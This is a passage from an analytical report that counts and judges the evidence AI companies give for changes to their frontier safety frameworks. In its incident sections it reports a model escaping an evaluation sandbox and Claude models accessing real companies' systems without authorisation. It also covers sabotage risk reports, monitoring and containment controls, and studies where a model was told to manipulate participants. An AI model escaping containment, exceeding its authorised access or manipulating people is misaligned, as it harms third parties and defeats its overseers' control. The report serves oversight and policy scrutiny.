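| **Google DeepMind, FSF 3.1** | **6** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **0** | **5** | **0** |
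| **All three** | **44** | **1** | **6** | **0** | **8** | **9** | **8** | **12** | **7** |
| **Share of all items** | | 2% | 14% | 0% | 18% | 20% | 18% | 27% | 16% |

No item has cited support, so the table has no column for it.

The next table lists each item's category, so a reader who disagrees with a classification can change it and recalculate the totals. OpenAI's items are numbered as in its appendix.

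| Reason | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation result | 2.0: security threat models | | |
| Experience | 2.0: testing for thresholds, testing intervals, evaluation methods; 3.4: automated research threshold | 2, 9 | |
| Threat reasoning | 2.0: autonomous replication, AI research threshold; 2.2: insiders; 3.3: novel weapons threshold | 4, 5, 7 | Higher security level |
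| Clarity | 2.0: trusted users; 3.1: all three points; 3.4: several reviewers | 1, 6, 11, 12 | |
| Convenience | 2.0: meaning of ASL, outcome-focused safeguards, new reports; 2.1: review of thresholds; 3.4: employee access, coverage dates | 8, 10 | |
| No reason | 2.0: accountability; 2.1: new thresholds; 3.0: rewrite; 3.2: Trust's powers; 3.3: off-cycle updates; 3.4: disclosure of redactions | 3 | The other five |

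The version 3.4 item on disclosing redactions came close to having a citation, because anyone can check whether the previous Risk Report met the standard. But that check would only confirm that Anthropic can follow the rule.

For 29 of the 44 items, about two thirds, the company cites only clarity or convenience, or gives no reason. It makes no claim about how dangerous the models are, what its tests found or how an attacker might behave. Some of these changes, such as adding a glossary, don't need such a claim. Others do, including the item in version 2.1 in which Anthropic added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two.

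Four of Anthropic's five items with asserted support are in version 2.0, from October 2024. The fifth is among the 15 items in the seven later versions. The company may have moved its explanations to its web page and posts, or it may have been revising smaller things, and the log doesn't show which.

OpenAI gives some reason for eleven of its twelve items, the highest rate of the three developers. Four of those reasons are clarity, though, and calling a change a clarification describes it more than it explains it. Google DeepMind has the lowest rate, giving a purpose for only one item in six.

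### How far the results depend on the rules

Six versions of the count show which figures are solid.

| What the count includes | Items | Cited | Asserted | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change logs, as the companies itemise them | 44 | 0 | 7 (16%) | 37 (84%) |
| The same, with compound items split | 66 | 0 | 8 (12%) | 58 (88%) |
| Only changes to thresholds, tracked capabilities or required safeguards | 18 | 0 | 3 (17%) | 15 (83%) |
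| Change logs, with statements about a whole version applied to its items | 44 | 0 | 18 (41%) | 26 (59%) |
| Change logs and announcements | 49 | 5 (10%) | 9 (18%) | 35 (71%) |
| Change logs, announcements and the text of the frameworks | 49 | 8 (16%) | 9 (18%) | 32 (65%) |

If compound items are split wherever they join changes to separate rules, thresholds, documents or duties, Anthropic's 26 items become 38, OpenAI's 12 become 18, and Google DeepMind's 6 become 10. The share with asserted support falls slightly and the share with no reason rises from 27% to 36%, because the companies tend to bundle the changes that they don't explain. Anthropic's accountability item becomes four changes without a reason. OpenAI explained why it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels but not the other half of that item, on how the High and Critical thresholds relate to underlying risks, so that half counts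 as having no reason after the split.

The full list gives a glossary the same weight as a biological weapons threshold, but counting only the more important changes gives almost the same shares of asserted and cited support. Of the 18 items that alter a threshold, the list of tracked capabilities or a required safeguard, three have asserted support and none has cited support.

Counting statements about a whole version as support for its individual changes would affect the asserted share more than any other choice, although it concerns only two sentences. OpenAI's opening statement about what it has learned would raise its items with asserted support from two to all twelve. Anthropic's entry for version 2.0 similarly opens by mentioning evaluation processes "inspired by safety case methodologies", which engineers use to make structured arguments that a system is safe. That phrase names a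 method but no document, and would add one item.

**Announcements.** The wider count includes OpenAI's April 2025 post, Google DeepMind's post on versions 3.0 and 3.1, Anthropic's post on version 3.0, and the entries for versions 2.0 and 3.1 on Anthropic's web page. It doesn't include Google DeepMind's announcement of version 2.0. Where a log has no list of changes, the headings in the post count as the items. This gives Anthropic and Google DeepMind three items each for version 3.0.

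Five citations appear in this count, four of them Anthropic's:

- The late evaluations in Anthropic's review of its first year support the longer testing interval.
- The same review's admission about the sixfold buffer supports the looser rules on evaluation methods.
- In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". This supports the separation of the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.
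- The same post mentions the Safeguards Report of May 2025 as a useful forerunner of the new Risk Reports. Readers can open that report, though they can't check how useful it was inside the company.

The fifth citation is Google DeepMind's research on manipulation, which Flynn and colleagues mention as the basis for the new manipulation threshold. They don't name a paper in that sentence, so counting it as a citation is also lenient.

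The post on version 3.0 also comes closer than anything else from the companies to tying a revision to evaluation results. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but these results don't establish that the risk is high. The company also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic names neither the tests nor the trial. However the changes are counted, none is supported by a named evaluation.

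The other additions are assertions, such as the claim that comments from unnamed readers prompted version 3.1 and the reason OpenAI gives in its post for its automated evaluations. In that post, OpenAI credits its own testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field" for the update as a whole, but it doesn't name any test or expert or connect these sources to particular changes.

Three more citations appear in the frameworks themselves, outside the lists of changes. In two footnotes, OpenAI writes that Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's five criteria and that OpenAI's two new reports parallel Anthropic's policy. Google defines its higher security level by reference to RAND's scale. So OpenAI published sources for its items 3 and 8, but someone who read only Appendix A would not know.

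None of the changes in the logs come with evidence, however the items are divided and weighted. Most changes overall also lack evidence when each generous choice is applied alone. Applying all of these choices together lowers the share with no support of any kind to 45% (22 of 49), and only eight changes have support that a reader can look up.

The asserted share is much less stable, ranging from 12% to 41% across the table. Four of the seven items in the basic count are debatable: the item on security threat models, Anthropic's remark that its most accurate tests change often, its admission of difficulty with the automated research threshold, and OpenAI's description of its earlier method for checking safeguards as "flawed". OpenAI doesn't say whether it discovered the flaw by trying the method or just by thinking about it. A stricter coder would keep only the other three items, about 7%.

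About two-thirds of the stated changes are attributed to clarity or convenience, or given no reason. That share stays about the same (68%) when compound items are split, but falls to about half when the announcements are included. The announcements mostly explain changes with arguments and claims of experience, and seldom cite sources.

The counts don't support ranking the three companies by how much evidence they cite, because counting one item differently would change the order. In the widest count, Anthropic has cited support for four of 28 changes, OpenAI for two of 12 and Google DeepMind for two of nine.

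### Limits of the count

One coder sorted the 44 items, and nobody independently repeated the work. About a third could reasonably go under a closely related reason. For example, Anthropic's rule that fewer employees see the completely unredacted Risk Reports is listed under convenience because the stated reason is how the company handles sensitive information as it grows. A coder who saw the rule as a precaution against leaks would have put it under threat reasoning. Most such disagreements would not change the support column, because the item would have no evidence under either heading.

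The items also vary widely in importance, and the companies decide how to divide their changes into items. The basic count treats Anthropic's entry for version 3.0 as one item with no stated reason. According to GovAI, earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Replacing that commitment with ones Anthropic could meet alone counts the same in the table as Google DeepMind's glossary. A company can also divide the same edits differently in different documents. Anthropic's August Risk Report appears to combine two separate items from version 3.4, on who sees unredacted reports and on disclosing redactions, under one heading.

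The count excludes the archive of Anthropic's former Roadmap goals. Including it would have raised the company's score, because the archive's entry on finding jailbreaks contains the supporting test.

METR's survey compares the contents of twelve companies' policies, and GovAI's analysis covers one revision by a single company. Neither counts revisions across companies, so neither can be used to check the shares reported here.

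The logs contain only 44 items, so one new document could also change the result considerably. If OpenAI's rewritten framework has another twelve-item log, and the company ties every item to the Hugging Face breach, the share of logged changes with cited evidence will rise from zero to 12 of 56, or 21%.

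## Changes tied to evaluation results, incidents or operating experience

Companies attribute some changes to test results, incidents or experience applying a rule. An outsider can then ask what the company observed, where it published this, and whether the evidence supports the new rule. All the examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, because Google DeepMind doesn't attribute any of the six changes it lists for version 3.1 to something it observed.

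### Autonomous replication and distillation

Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive and spread without human help, for example by copying itself to new machines and finding the resources to keep running. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic treated this ability as a threshold, so a model that reached it would automatically need stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 made it a checkpoint, so reaching it prompts further evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but doesn't automatically require them.

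Anthropic says it set the old threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats. It then writes "We now believe" that replication abilities at the levels it first considered would not require ASL-3 safeguards. The word "now" implies that something changed the company's mind, but the entry includes no test result, threat analysis or expert opinion.

Tests can show whether a model is able to copy itself, and therefore whether it has reached the threshold, but not whether the threshold is in the right place. That depends on how a replicating model would pay for computing power, how quickly someone would notice and shut it down, and how much harm it could cause before then. Assessing these factors requires a threat model, and its absence is a more serious gap than the missing test.

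Anthropic's admission that the old threshold was a placeholder helps its case, since a placeholder takes less evidence to remove than a carefully chosen limit. But the phrase "at the levels we initially considered" implies that a higher level of replication ability might still require ASL-3, and Anthropic doesn't describe that level in the entry.

Six months later, OpenAI similarly moved replication out of its tracked categories because the threat model was immature. An immature threat model is a good reason for more research, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. OpenAI left open the option of tracking replication again by listing conversion to a tracked category as its potential response. The two companies may have been responding to the same shift of opinion among researchers, but neither cites one in its explanation.

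The distillation change has a clearer link to testing. Anthropic dropped its commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, on the grounds that these models had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. A distilled copy has at most roughly the same abilities as the original, so if reliable tests show that the original can't help with a weapon, the copy probably can't either.

Anthropic's web page entry for the same day refers readers to published overviews of some of those tests, the capability assessments for Claude 3.0 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The changelog item doesn't link to them. Further down the page, Anthropic admits that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It considered the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low, and said it had disclosed the limitations in its internal Capability Report,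 which outsiders can't read.

A finding that a model lacks an ability also goes out of date faster than a finding that it has one. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, its successors probably can too, but a model that can't might be followed by one that can. Testers may also have missed an ability because they didn't push hard enough. OpenAI accepts this in version 2 of its framework, which treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. Findings of inability can therefore justify lighter protection for the tested models for a while, but they are weak support for a lasting change to a rule. Anthropic's removal of the distillation commitment has no expiry date, although the company writes that distillation remains a concern for more capable models.

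### Biology tests and unclear thresholds

Anthropic's fullest account of what it learned from its evaluations is in its February 2026 post on version 3.0 of its framework. It had hoped that capability thresholds would help build agreement about risk. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would install the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But Anthropic writes that the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

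Anthropic gives biology as an example, because neither quick tests nor a laboratory trial it supported could settle how dangerous its models were. It calls the trial's results "ambiguous" without giving figures, so it is unclear what the trial found. A small trial might have found no clear difference between people with and without the model because it had too few participants to detect one. A larger trial might have ruled out a big benefit but not a modest one. That result would help a developer considerably in deciding where to put a threshold, whereas the small trial's would be almost no help. Even a precise result would have applied to a model that newer ones had already overtaken.

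These observations support one part of the rewrite fairly well. If fixed tests can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, it makes sense for a developer to assemble all its evidence into an argument. Version 3.0 moved in that direction, and in the current version Anthropic asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that companies' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly.

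The observations give much less support to dropping the old commitment to pause. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a reason for caution, and when Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and reports that they proved feasible at a reasonable cost. It also credits the old policy with pushing it to build better classifiers.

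By Anthropic's account, its experience with the old commitments was mostly good. It justifies loosening them with a forecast that one company might be unable to put the safeguards for higher levels in place, along with slow government action and the argument about competitors. Anthropic does connect its evaluations to this case, since its uncertainty gave it only a weak argument for asking others to act. This explains why it failed to persuade others, but doesn't show that its own models need less protection.

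In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi relays a harsher criticism from aysja, who argues that if Anthropic can't trust its own measurements of the capabilities that might trigger a pause, that counts against its whole attempt at voluntary self-governance. This seems too strong as a general claim, because admitting that tests have stopped working is better than having false confidence in them. But the criticism does identify the problem that version 3.0 has to solve. A policy built on strong arguments needs somebody to judge them, and thezvi concludes that the new version depends mainly on trust in the company.

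Because it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic also committed, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports examine how a misaligned model might undermine the company's work. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, although it had decided that the model had not crossed the threshold and the policy did not yet require such an analysis. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy required regular Risk Reports.

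Here the response fits the observation well, since a company that can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold can act in some respects as though it had. Neither the changelog entry for version 3.0 nor the post about it mentions the sabotage reports.

### OpenAI's test results in 2025

In the introduction to version 2 of its framework, OpenAI writes that its evaluations had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It does not give or link to any results alongside this claim.

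Some of the evidence appears later in the document, where OpenAI describes biology tests that domain experts developed. The tests cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI refers readers to the system cards for its o1 and Operator models, the reports it publishes alongside new releases, for more on the tests. It doesn't cite the system cards to support the sentence in the introduction.

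Version 2 of OpenAI's framework put more weight on safeguards because OpenAI forecast that its models would soon be able to cause severe harm. The test results alone don't support that change, since a finding that models are too weak to be dangerous would, if anything, suggest that safeguards could wait. The results do explain why the old approach had worked until then. The models' own limitations had kept them safe, so the main task was to measure capabilities.

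OpenAI's introduction didn't show successive models' scores approaching a threshold, which could have supported the forecast, and readers in April 2025 had no way to tell how close OpenAI thought the threshold was. The forecast held up at least for cybersecurity, where OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level less than a year and a half later.

OpenAI's item on the "flawed" way it used to check safeguards also implies an observation. The item doesn't explain the flaw, but a likely one is that repeating capability tests with safeguards in place only shows whether a model refuses dangerous questions when someone asks them plainly. A model that refuses them all gets a low score, even if a determined user could get answers with a jailbreak. If this was the problem, OpenAI didn't need an experiment to find it, and the change is well founded without cited evidence.

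### What Anthropic learned from its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and found four shortfalls. It published them on its web page but not in the changelog, although version 2.0 has a related item for each.

| Shortfall, from the web page | Anthropic's response, from the web page | Related item in the changelog |
|---|---|---|
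| It completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended | Defined the interval more clearly and extended it to six months | Six months, because frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing |
| It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks named in the policy, without updating the policy | Resolved the ambiguity over whether it had to update the policy | An affirmative case that a model is far from a threshold, in place of prespecified tests |
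| Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step | Began to track such gaps systematically | A general duty to match the effort of likely adversaries, in place of rules such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation |
| It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer | Noted the situation in the new policy | Informal estimates of how further scaling will affect a model, in place of the buffer |

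Anthropic's move from a three-month to a six-month evaluation interval is the clearest example of the limits of using a shortfall to justify a new rule. Finishing three days late might justify a few days' grace, but not doubling the interval. Anthropic's better argument is that the delay let its teams refine their methods and produce better evaluations, and that a longer interval should avoid rushed work. This claim is plausible, though it rests on one case judged by the people who ran the tests.

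How long a company can safely wait between tests depends on how much its models improve in that time, and neither the web page nor the changelog includes evidence of this. The separate trigger for growth in effective compute limits the danger, so the calendar rule matters mainly for improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompting or tools, which can add abilities without a large increase in compute. After the change, those improvements could accumulate for twice as long before a comprehensive assessment.

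In the changelog, Anthropic writes that its most accurate tests change so often that having its board approve them in advance is impractical, but it gives no specific example. The best evidence for this claim is a case on the web page, which Anthropic doesn't connect to the changelog item. The policy had specified placeholder autonomy tasks, and Anthropic replaced them with tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which it considered a stronger measure of the same benchmark.

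The change makes shortfalls harder to identify. In its review, Anthropic could find at least three of its four shortfalls because the old policy specified the number of months, the tasks and the size of the buffer. Under more general rules, the same conduct might not count as a shortfall. A reviewer can tell whether a company tested its models within three months much more easily than whether its effort matched that of a potential adversary.

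Anthropic's response to the missing elicitation techniques fits what it found, since tracking omissions is a sensible remedy for carelessness. The review gives less support to removing the fixed share of compute. Anthropic argues in the changelog that new research can make specific methods outdated, but some of its testers had left out best-of-N sampling and step-by-step reasoning, which were established techniques.

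The buffer is harder to judge. Anthropic could not confidently predict how a model's abilities would grow with a sixfold increase in scale, and a company shouldn't keep a rule it can't follow. But if it can't measure a safety margin, it has no evidence that the margin is unnecessary. Anthropic could have compensated by applying stronger safeguards earlier, for example. Instead, it relied on rough predictions and judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future.

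Anthropic concluded from the four cases that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. Three of the four shortfalls led it to loosen the related rule. That may have been right in each case, but it was a judgement about the rules, because a breach alone doesn't show whether the rule or the company's conduct should change.

OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which had played no operational part in its work. That is a reasonable ground for dropping them, because a label that nobody acts on adds clutter. But the levels could also have given the public an early warning, and Google DeepMind later moved in the opposite direction by adding Tracked Capability Levels to catch less extreme risks sooner.

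Anthropic's latest change based on experience is the version 3.4 revision of its threshold for automated AI research. The company had found the earlier wording hard to apply to a case that came up in discussion. This difficulty supports clarifying the wording, but it doesn't support the particular answer Anthropic chose for the case, which rests on an argument about whether a trend would continue.

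Future reviews may produce better evidence. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the main procedures. Its board also receives quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance. Neither commitment requires Anthropic to publish the findings, and the company says only that it "may" give public notice of a substantiated report involving a material safety risk.

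When Anthropic set its goal of finding jailbreaks, it said in advance how it would judge success, so readers could check its claim of completion against that standard. The same approach would suit changes to its rules. If Anthropic had said in 2023 what experience would lead it to lengthen the testing interval, the 2024 change would have been easier to assess.

### The 2026 incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident involving Hugging Face that occurred during a model evaluation. Nine days later, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real companies' systems without authorisation. By early December, neither company appeared to have published a new version of its framework in response, so neither change log includes the incidents.

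In its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "added urgency" to its work on safeguards. This is a weaker claim than saying they caused the changes. On the same day, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

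By the time of the announcement, OpenAI already required stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and tighter barriers between riskier work and the internet. It also monitored all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It had not yet changed the framework, but wrote that it "will evolve" the document to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. The Next Web reported this as a rewrite, which OpenAI's post partly supports, since the company says it needs an approach that extends beyond the current framework.

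The incident strongly supports wider monitoring because it exposed a gap in coverage. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not applied it to every run with tools. According to The Next Web, the model that escaped was not being monitored, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

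In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) made the link more direct than the August post had. It said the incident showed why OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed environment) as its only means of containment. One escape establishes that, but it doesn't show how much protection is needed, so the 30-minute target for alerts and the roughly 20% overhead for monitoring must rest on engineering judgement or other tests. OpenAI says it continuously has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new system. The results of those attempts would be better evidence that the controls work than the original incident is.

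The incident also points to a gap in the framework's scope. OpenAI warned in Version 2 that a model with High cyber capability and the ability to act for long periods without direction might bypass sandboxing and monitoring. It required safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal deployment, but a test run is neither kind of deployment. Extending the rules to training and testing would be a direct response to the July incident.

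By contrast, the evidence on Astra led to stronger protection under existing rules. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. This is the ordinary use of a threshold, and OpenAI did not have to edit the document first, although version 2 still lacked a standard for Critical safeguards.

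Version 2 helps explain why an incident need not lead to a new version. OpenAI commits to review its safeguards, but not the framework, if it finds reasonable evidence that the safeguards are not working. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the framework, can also handle an urgent risk through a fast track. The framework is due for review at least once a year, so the first review would have been due in April 2026, three months before the incident. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the outcome of these reviews, so a review that ended without a change would leave no public record.

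OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May, before the breach, so it could not reflect any effect of that incident (OpenAI, 2026). In it, OpenAI explains how its practices fit new legal requirements and says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. One section covers how the company responds to critical safety incidents.

The delay has left the framework out of date in at least one place. Version 2 still includes the statement that OpenAI has no models with Critical capability, although the company wrote on 7 August that it could not rule out such capability in Astra and has since placed the model at the Critical level. The new version's change log will be most useful if it separates the changes prompted by the breach from those prompted by Astra, because the two events support different revisions.

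No comparable announcement from Anthropic links its incidents to a revision of its policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, three weeks before the disclosure, so Anthropic could not have cited the disclosure as a reason for the version's five changes. The section on policy changes in Anthropic's August Risk Report has no heading for the incidents. Readers would more naturally look for the incidents' effects in the report's sections on sandboxing and monitoring during training and evaluations.

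There may be a good reason for leaving the policy alone. The Next Web attributes the incidents to misconfigured evaluations, and one such mistake would usually call for correcting the test rather than changing the policy. Three incidents of the same kind make a stronger case for a standing rule on how Anthropic isolates its tests, because they suggest that fixing each test separately may not be enough. Anthropic could adopt such a rule internally without changing its policy, and its commitment to record changes applies only to the policy's text.

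## Changes tied to research, outside experts or other companies' frameworks

When a company cites published research for a change, readers first have to work out which paper the company means and which part of the change it supports. After that, the research should be easier to check than an internal test, because anyone can open the paper.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) had no threshold for manipulation. In September 2025, version 3.0 added one for models that can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could reasonably lead to severe harm.

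Google labelled the manipulation threshold exploratory and called research into manipulation as a severe risk "nascent". Still, a model that reaches the threshold needs an approved safety case before external release, and Google recommends a security level for its weights. Version 3.0 also had exploratory thresholds for misalignment, but Google described those as illustrative and set no rules for when the risk would be acceptable. The manipulation threshold therefore needs better support than the misalignment thresholds do.

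When Flynn and colleagues announced the threshold, they credited the company's own research without naming a paper. They probably meant *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which came out seventeen months earlier and uses similar terms. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that weaken a person's ability to decide. They catalogue possible harms and the psychological mechanisms behind them, and argue that chatbots bring new risks because they can adjust to each reply, influence someone in small steps over a long conversation, and talk to too many people for anyone to review the exchanges.

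This conceptual paper gives companies good reason to track manipulation and a definition to start from. But it doesn't include an experiment, so it can't show how large an effect would make a model dangerous.

Google DeepMind was also running experiments by then. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, a representative said the company had developed "a new suite of evaluations which includes human participant studies". The representative was answering a question about how Google was limiting the danger and did not present the studies as the reason for the threshold.

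*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), published six months after the threshold, gives the fullest account of the studies. Google DeepMind had released some of the results in November 2025, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and the Gemini 3 Pro model card.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The topics were public policy, personal finance and health. Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest had at least five exchanges with the model while it argued for one side.

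The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both chat groups. They instructed it to use manipulative tactics in one group and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation in the other. Participants then recorded their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up some of a small bonus. The charities, investment funds and food supplements were all fictitious.

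| Outcome, compared with reading cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | More often in both chat groups | More often in both, and most often with manipulative instructions | Less often when the model had only a goal |
| Switched sides | More often in both chat groups | More often in both chat groups | More often with manipulative instructions |
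| Agreed to a step that cost nothing | More often in both chat groups (petition) | No significant difference (financial adviser) | No significant difference (health adviser) |
| Gave up or risked money | No significant difference (donation) | More often in both chat groups (investment) | No significant difference (supplement trial) |

The researchers also used a language model, checked against human judgements, to look for eight manipulative tactics in the public policy chats, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chat model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Participants in the two groups still changed their views at similar rates. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less change and disparaging other groups with more, but the researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple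 comparisons.

If Google DeepMind had similar results in September 2025, they would have supported two of its choices. The first was to track manipulation, since the model changed people's views on policy and money more than cards did. The second was to define the threshold by a model's effect on people rather than by how often it uses manipulative tactics, since using more of them didn't reliably lead to more success.

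The results give little support for where the threshold is set, mainly because nobody in the studies could be seriously harmed. Akbulut and colleagues considered it unethical to cause real harm, so they measured small decisions about invented products and causes. They suggest, plausibly, that slight harms to individuals could add up to large harm across a society, but their studies covered only one-to-one conversations and did not test this.

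Akbulut and colleagues' main measure also counts every change of mind, whatever caused it. Someone who moved their money after learning something true about a fund counts the same as someone the model misled. The researchers acknowledge this, and call the measure "persuasive efficacy" for that reason.

The comparison with cards fits Google's framework, which measures extra harm against a world without generative AI. But in that world, someone running an influence campaign would still have salespeople, advertisers and human callers, all of whom might be more persuasive than six cards. The choice of cards matters too. The model did worst on health, perhaps partly because the health cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing.

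Google doesn't put a number on "substantially", so readers can't tell whether the effect sizes in these studies cross the threshold. "Systematically" is also hard to apply because the results varied so much. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States.

OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own, a contrast Axios pointed out. The studies can't show which company was right, because the companies disagree largely about whether persuasion can cause severe harm.

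Google has not changed its wording in response to the studies. Version 3.1 came out about three weeks after Google DeepMind (2026) announced the results, and the definition of the threshold and the note calling it exploratory are unchanged. The company uses the studies for testing, and describes them as the foundation for how it checks models for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on manipulation threat models and independent external testing, so the next version of the framework could cite much more evidence.

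### RAND's scale and Security Level 2+

RAND's scale grades how well a developer protects its model weights from theft. Each level sets security goals for resisting a particular class of attacker, and higher levels require stronger protection. Google DeepMind adopts the goals but not the specific measures RAND lists as examples.

| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
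| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Manipulation | No threshold | 2 | 2+ |
| Accelerating AI research | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fully automating AI research | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind changed the definitions of several thresholds but kept the security levels the same, with slightly different labels. In version 2.0, it recommended security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". In version 3.0, it wrote "Security level 2" and explained the connection to RAND in a footnote, which left room for Google to define a level of its own.

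In version 3.1 of its framework, Google defines security level 2+ as RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced outside attackers who don't work for a state. Google's examples include a dedicated team for insider risks, background checks for staff with sensitive access, checks for tampering in training data, and a round-the-clock search for intruders.

Google cites RAND for the baseline, but RAND's scale can't show why level 2 was no longer enough. Google cites no incident, security test or threat assessment to support the increase. The widest count includes this change among those with a citation, which is a generous reading of the evidence.

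The explanations beside each threshold don't help either, because Google barely edited them. In the cyber entry, for example, Google argues that the cost of "higher levels of security" is probably not justified because defenders could use AI too. It made this argument for level 2 in September 2025 and for level 2+ seven months later. This may be a reasonable argument against going to level 3, but it doesn't explain the move from 2 to 2+.

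A broader view of the threat may partly explain the checks on training data. In version 3.0, Google's security rules for misuse were about the theft of weights. In version 3.1, it added unauthorised modification. Google doesn't make this connection in the change log.

Google also writes in version 3.1 that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, already deal effectively with the risk of insider misuse at its misuse thresholds, and that it needs no additional measures. This seems to conflict with level 2+, which adds protection against insiders. The two are compatible if the statement is about employees using a model to cause harm and level 2+ is about employees stealing or altering the model's weights. Google probably means this, since it discusses them under separate headings, but it doesn't spell out the distinction.

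Google has a good reason to withhold the details, because it tests its security infrastructure with simulated attacks and publishing the results could reveal weaknesses to real attackers. But it could safely name the month of a security review and say that the review led it to strengthen protection against insiders. Readers would then know that a review took place, though they would still have to trust Google about the findings.

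### OpenAI's credits to Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI cites outside sources most precisely in two footnotes crediting Anthropic and Meta. It writes that its adoption of the two new reports "parallels" Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework informed OpenAI's five criteria "in part". The criteria require the harm to be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

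Each footnote names another company, one of its documents and the relevant part of OpenAI's framework, so readers can compare the two texts. This is unusual because a company that credits a competitor admits that the competitor had the idea first, and may invite unflattering comparisons. OpenAI also links to a specific copy of Anthropic's policy, which is useful because Anthropic has revised the policy six times since.

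In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google writes that the "broader conversation" about safety frameworks informed its own, and links to pages from the UK government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Google lists more organisations than OpenAI does, but readers can't tell what it took from any of them.

OpenAI's credits don't make clear what it borrowed. "Parallels" could mean that OpenAI borrowed the idea of the reports or reached it independently. "In part" doesn't specify which of the five criteria came from Meta or how OpenAI adapted them. This matters more for the criteria than for the reports, because OpenAI used the criteria to decide which dangers to track. Applying them led OpenAI to move nuclear capabilities to a research category and drop persuasion.

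The footnotes also show only where an idea came from. Anthropic had introduced its two kinds of report only six months earlier, and OpenAI doesn't discuss whether they had improved any of Anthropic's decisions. If several companies copied a weak criterion from one another, each could cite the others and the criterion would be no better. Showing that the five criteria work would require other evidence, such as a test of whether they would have identified the past technologies that caused severe harm.

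### Unnamed experts and methods

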